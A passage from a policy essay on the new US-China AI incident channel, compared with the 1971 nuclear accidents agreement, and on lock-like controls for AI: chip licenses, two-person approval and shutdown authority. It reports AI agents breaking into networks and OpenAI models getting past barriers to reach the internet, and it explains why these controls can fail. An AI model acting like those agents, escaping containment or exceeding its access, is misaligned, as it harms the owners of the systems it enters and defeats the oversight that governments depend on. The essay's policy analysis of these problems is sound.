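| Notification without blame | 7% | 86% |

An innocent government clears itself much more often and more convincingly under the second policy. But one time in ten it fails to open the records, perhaps because the company has lost them, and B then becomes nearly certain of an attack. A refusal under the first policy is weaker evidence of an attack, because innocent governments refuse so often.

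A notification also needs a quick answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing US military hotline with China. Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States in 2023. She expects them to wait for the leadership to agree on a response, which may take days. If B behaved like this, A's warning could go unanswered while B's forces prepared to retaliate. If A sent the technical details directly to the grid operator as well as to the military, B's engineers could still use them that night.

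Both policies fail if the company doesn't know what its agent is doing. B would either retaliate against a government that cannot explain the attack or be notified a week late. Real-time monitoring would help under either policy, and B could reasonably demand it before any blackout. Months after a blackout, once power is back and the records have been examined, B could also claim compensation from A without making A's leaders fear an immediate attack.

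## Locks and incident channels for AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for telling each other about AI incidents, the kind of link country A needed in the blackout example. They have published very little about how it will work. AI has no real equivalent of the coded lock, though researchers and lawmakers have suggested controls that would do part of what the lock does.

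### What the two governments announced

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted, and that the talks left out chip export controls. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned talks about AI but no alert system.

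Xi's visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. But late that Friday night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, but used the term "AI" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House expected the next exchange of views by November, and Beijing expected it in November.

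A week later Bessent told the news site Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The two governments had probably agreed to have a line but not on when to use it. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

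Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration they issued that day with Vladimir Putin covered United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war rather than AI, according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held the exchange planned for November, or whether anyone can use the channel yet.

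### A promise about human control

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said on CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In a narrower version, he said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported the following week that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

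A drone that chose a single truck to attack would break the version of Bessent's promise that covers "any" military decision, but probably not the one that covers "major" operations. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies the evidence or one who approves whatever appears on the screen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. If a system recommended 300 strikes during an eight-hour shift and one officer had to approve them all, he would have an average of 96 seconds for each.

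The United States and China have put narrower or vaguer promises in writing. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's published account of the September 2026 meeting states that AI "must be kept under human control". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) considers this an echo of the 2024 wording.

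A promise about military decisions would not have covered the Medicare break-in, because OpenAI's agent was doing civilian research, but it would matter if an army's own AI system attacked without orders. If both governments had published a clear limit, such an attack would cross it, and the victim could cite the text. A promise known mainly from an American official's television interview gives the victim much less to cite.

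### Compared with the 1971 agreement

The Accidents Measures Agreement is short, but it gives officials far more guidance than the two governments have published about the AI channel.

| Subject | 1971 agreement | AI channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards (Article 1) | Each side maintains and improves its own, as it thinks necessary | No published duty; Bessent expects the sides to share testing methods |
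| Trigger (Article 2) | Accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incidents with a possible nuclear detonation and a risk of nuclear war | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined |
| Duty to notify (Article 2) | Immediate | None published |
| Duty to stop the system (Article 2) | Every effort to make the weapon harmless or destroy it | None published |
| Warning signs (Article 3) | Report unidentified objects and interference with warning systems | None published |
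| Advance notice (Article 4) | Planned missile launches beyond national territory toward the other side | None published |
| Line used (Article 6) | The hotline for urgent messages | A direct channel, with no operator named |

The most serious gap is that the channel has no defined trigger. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what kind of notice each side would give. If only threats to national security count, as in the original American proposal, a break-in like the one at Medicare might not qualify, since Australian officials rated its impact as low. But if every wrongful access by an AI agent produced an urgent message, officials would soon stop treating them as urgent. Washington and Moscow solved a similar problem by sending routine notices through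 the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and reserving the hotline for heads of government.

A trigger also has to specify who must report. Bessent told Axios about Kimi, a Chinese model that sent sensitive Chinese data to the American AI company Anthropic. The harm was to China, but an American company had received the data. A rule requiring only the country whose model misbehaves to report would not have helped China much. China needed a rule closer to Article 3, which requires the side that notices a sign of trouble to report it.

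An AI agreement could require more than the 1971 agreement did about stopping the system. Washington could have done little about a submarine-launched missile in flight, but a company can usually shut down an agent on its own servers soon after deciding to.

Advance notice would probably work less well for AI. An unannounced missile stands out in an empty sky, but criminals and spies probe computer networks all day, so an unannounced agent would look like one more intruder. A company could help defenders recognize its agent by announcing the internet addresses it was using for a test, but an agent that escaped might well reach its target from other addresses.

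### How a company's incident would reach the line

Companies run many of the agents that might cause an incident, so a government can report only what the companies tell it or what its own agencies discover. No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord on superintelligence that leading companies signed at the White House commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify regulators or set deadlines for reporting.

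Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report hacks and other incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator. The Commerce Department's AI testing center has a budget of only $15 million a year, so it is unlikely to find many incidents by itself.

China's government has much more power over its companies, but Delo describes a different weakness there. The internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other agencies share oversight of AI. Some of these agencies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand to see a company's most advanced models or internal logs.

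Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 30% chance of noticing an incident within a day and a 60% chance of then telling its government. The government has an 80% chance of promptly sending a message, and the other government has an 80% chance of acting on it. The chain then works about 12% of the time. If both governments always did their part, that would rise to 18%. If instead the company's two chances rose to 90% each, the chain would work 52% of the time. Monitoring and reporting rules for companies may therefore improve the channel more than any change the two governments make to the line itself.

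### Proposals to fill the gaps

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security. They modeled it on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft operating close to each other. They were concerned that a rival who sees an autonomous military vehicle behave strangely may not know whether anyone ordered it to. Such rules suit ships and aircraft because others can watch what they do. They would be harder to apply to the break-ins of 2026, when the Australian government did not notice the agent.

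Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published proposals written with computer attacks in mind. Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Her rule would let a government order such an attack but not let a machine begin one, much as Kennedy's locks kept a battery commander from arming a shell on his own. A government that ordered an attack and then blamed a malfunction would gain less under this rule, because it would be admitting that its system had acted without a human decision.

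Jiang proposes explicitly barring AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, The Straits Times reported. The two countries would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants them to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they don't use the phrase for very different amounts of machine autonomy. This would address the vagueness in Bessent's account. Jiang's military hotline is meant for fast-moving incidents in which one country's defensive AI automatically responds to suspicious activity. The other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

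Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. China has an obvious office to handle them, the arms control department of its foreign ministry, which has a formal AI portfolio. In the United States, several agencies share responsibility for AI.

Lonergan thinks it is more useful to judge the September announcements as confidence-building measures than as arms control, because they are voluntary and would not restrain either country's AI development. She also points out that they include no enforcement or verification. The 1971 nuclear agreement had no inspectors or penalties either, but it was binding and specified what the two sides had to report.

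She thinks both governments want the military advantages of AI but fear how it could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. She cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. This shared fear gives them a reason to use the channel, but their rivalry makes each cautious about what it says.

### Unanswered calls and guarded secrets

Carla Freeman, who doubts the value of the military hotline with China, adds that China's rigid hierarchy discourages junior officers from taking the initiative with their American counterparts. Her example, the refused calls of 2023, fits some AI incidents better than others. The Americans were calling about a Chinese balloon, so anyone who answered risked saying something the leadership had not approved. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese network, Washington would be calling with an explanation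 and technical details, and the officer in Beijing would only have to pass them on.

The objection is much stronger when the agent is Chinese. Someone in Beijing would have to send the first message, possibly before the leadership had settled on an account of what happened. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a short form that a junior duty officer may send without asking anyone. They could also send test messages every week. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". But the form is useful only if China's leaders really allow the officer to send it, and they have not publicly agreed to this.

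Governments may also fear what a report would reveal about their technology. An account of how an agent broke in could show a rival how capable the model is and how closely its developer watches it. Politics on both sides adds to this caution. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

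A report can be useful without revealing much. Under the 1988 launch agreement, a country can warn of a submarine missile test by naming only a quarter of an ocean. An AI report could give only the systems affected, the time, the addresses the agent used, how it got in and whether it has stopped. The sender would not have to explain how the company trained its model. The method of entry is the hardest part to share, because the same flaw may exist in the sender's own hospitals and power stations, which gives the sender a reason to repair them before telling the victim.

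Governments may be more willing to report dangerous incidents than minor ones. Suppose a war would do a government 1,000 units of harm, and a report would give away secrets worth 5 units. If the report cuts the chance of war from 5% to 1%, it prevents 40 units of expected harm, and the government should send it. For a minor incident, a report might cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.02%, preventing only 0.8 units, and the government would keep quiet. Fear of disclosure is therefore a weak reason for silence in an emergency. It could still stop governments from reporting the small incidents that would give them practice, which is another reason to send test messages that contain no secrets.

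### What could work like a PAL

A permissive action link (PAL) guards against one known act on one nuclear weapon, and the weapon does nothing to get around the lock. An AI agent is already running, can do harm in many ways, and may find a route past a barrier, as OpenAI's models did when they reached the internet. People can also copy a model, which they can't do with a bomb.

The closest hardware equivalent to a nuclear weapon's lock would be a chip that needs an authorization code. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building controls into AI chips, including operating licenses that an authority would have to renew. Such a lock would make stolen or smuggled chips useless once their licenses ran out, much as Wiesner wanted to make captured nuclear weapons worthless. It would not have prevented the break-ins at Medicare or Hugging Face, because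 OpenAI was running its tests on computers it was entitled to use. An agent's computations on a chip look much the same whether it is breaking into a website or doing the research its operators asked for.

The length of the license creates its own always/never dilemma. If licenses last 30 days and the authority decides at a random moment to stop renewing one, the chip will run for another 15 days on average. One-hour licenses would stop it sooner, but a fault at the licensing office could shut down every hospital and bank that relied on the chips.

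A foreign buyer would also worry that the United States could switch off the chips it bought, as Pakistan worried about American locks for its weapons. Bessent told CNBC that China is already trying to build its own chips and has ordered few of the American ones it is allowed to buy. American officials restrict access to chips mainly through export rules. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to tighten those rules further, including for overseas data centers where Chinese firms can rent computing power.

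Two-person approval would lock the action instead of the chip. Two people would have to agree before an agent could send money, change a file on somebody else's server or use a password it had found. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar rule for identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That works because a match is a single, recognizable event. A break-in may consist of hundreds of ordinary web requests, none of which would necessarily look risky enough to need approval.

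The number of approvals is also a problem. If a company runs 10,000 agents and each proposes five risky actions a day, two people must check each of the 50,000 requests. At two minutes per check, that would occupy about 417 full-time staff, many of whom would probably start approving requests without reading them. The two approvers are also not fully independent if both rely on the agent's own description of the action, like two officers in one launch center looking at the same false warning.

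Shutdown authority allows an official or a company to stop a system that is already doing harm. It is closer to a self-destruct device than to a PAL, which keeps a weapon locked until someone unlocks it. An AI system keeps running until someone shuts it down, so a shutdown switch depends on someone noticing the problem. Even a perfect switch would have gone unused until OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in.

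Shutting down an AI is even harder when it has many copies. If 200 copies of a harmful agent were running on different computers, and officials had a 99% chance of stopping each one, they would have about a 13% chance of stopping them all, assuming the failures were unrelated. Bessent told Axios that anyone in the world can import powerful Chinese open-source models. Officials can't switch off a model on a stranger's computer. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down the copies they still controlled, but not copies outside their control.

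The American government has not settled who should hold such authority. Bessent told Axios that federal reviews of new models are voluntary, but that the administration reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory proceeds despite safety concerns. That might stop a release that officials know about, but it does not provide a procedure for stopping an agent at short notice.

A lock may work better on the equipment an AI system could attack than on the AI system itself. Bessent also said the United States should worry more about "resilience and defense". Opening a circuit breaker or changing a safety system's settings is, like arming a bomb, a known act on a single physical object, so a passive device can guard it. If the safety equipment in the blackout example had accepted changes only after someone turned a key beside it, the agent's test file would have had no effect, no matter which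 company's model had written it or how many copies of the model were running. The grid's operators would be somewhat slower, because an engineer would have to drive to the site to change a setting, even on the night of a storm.
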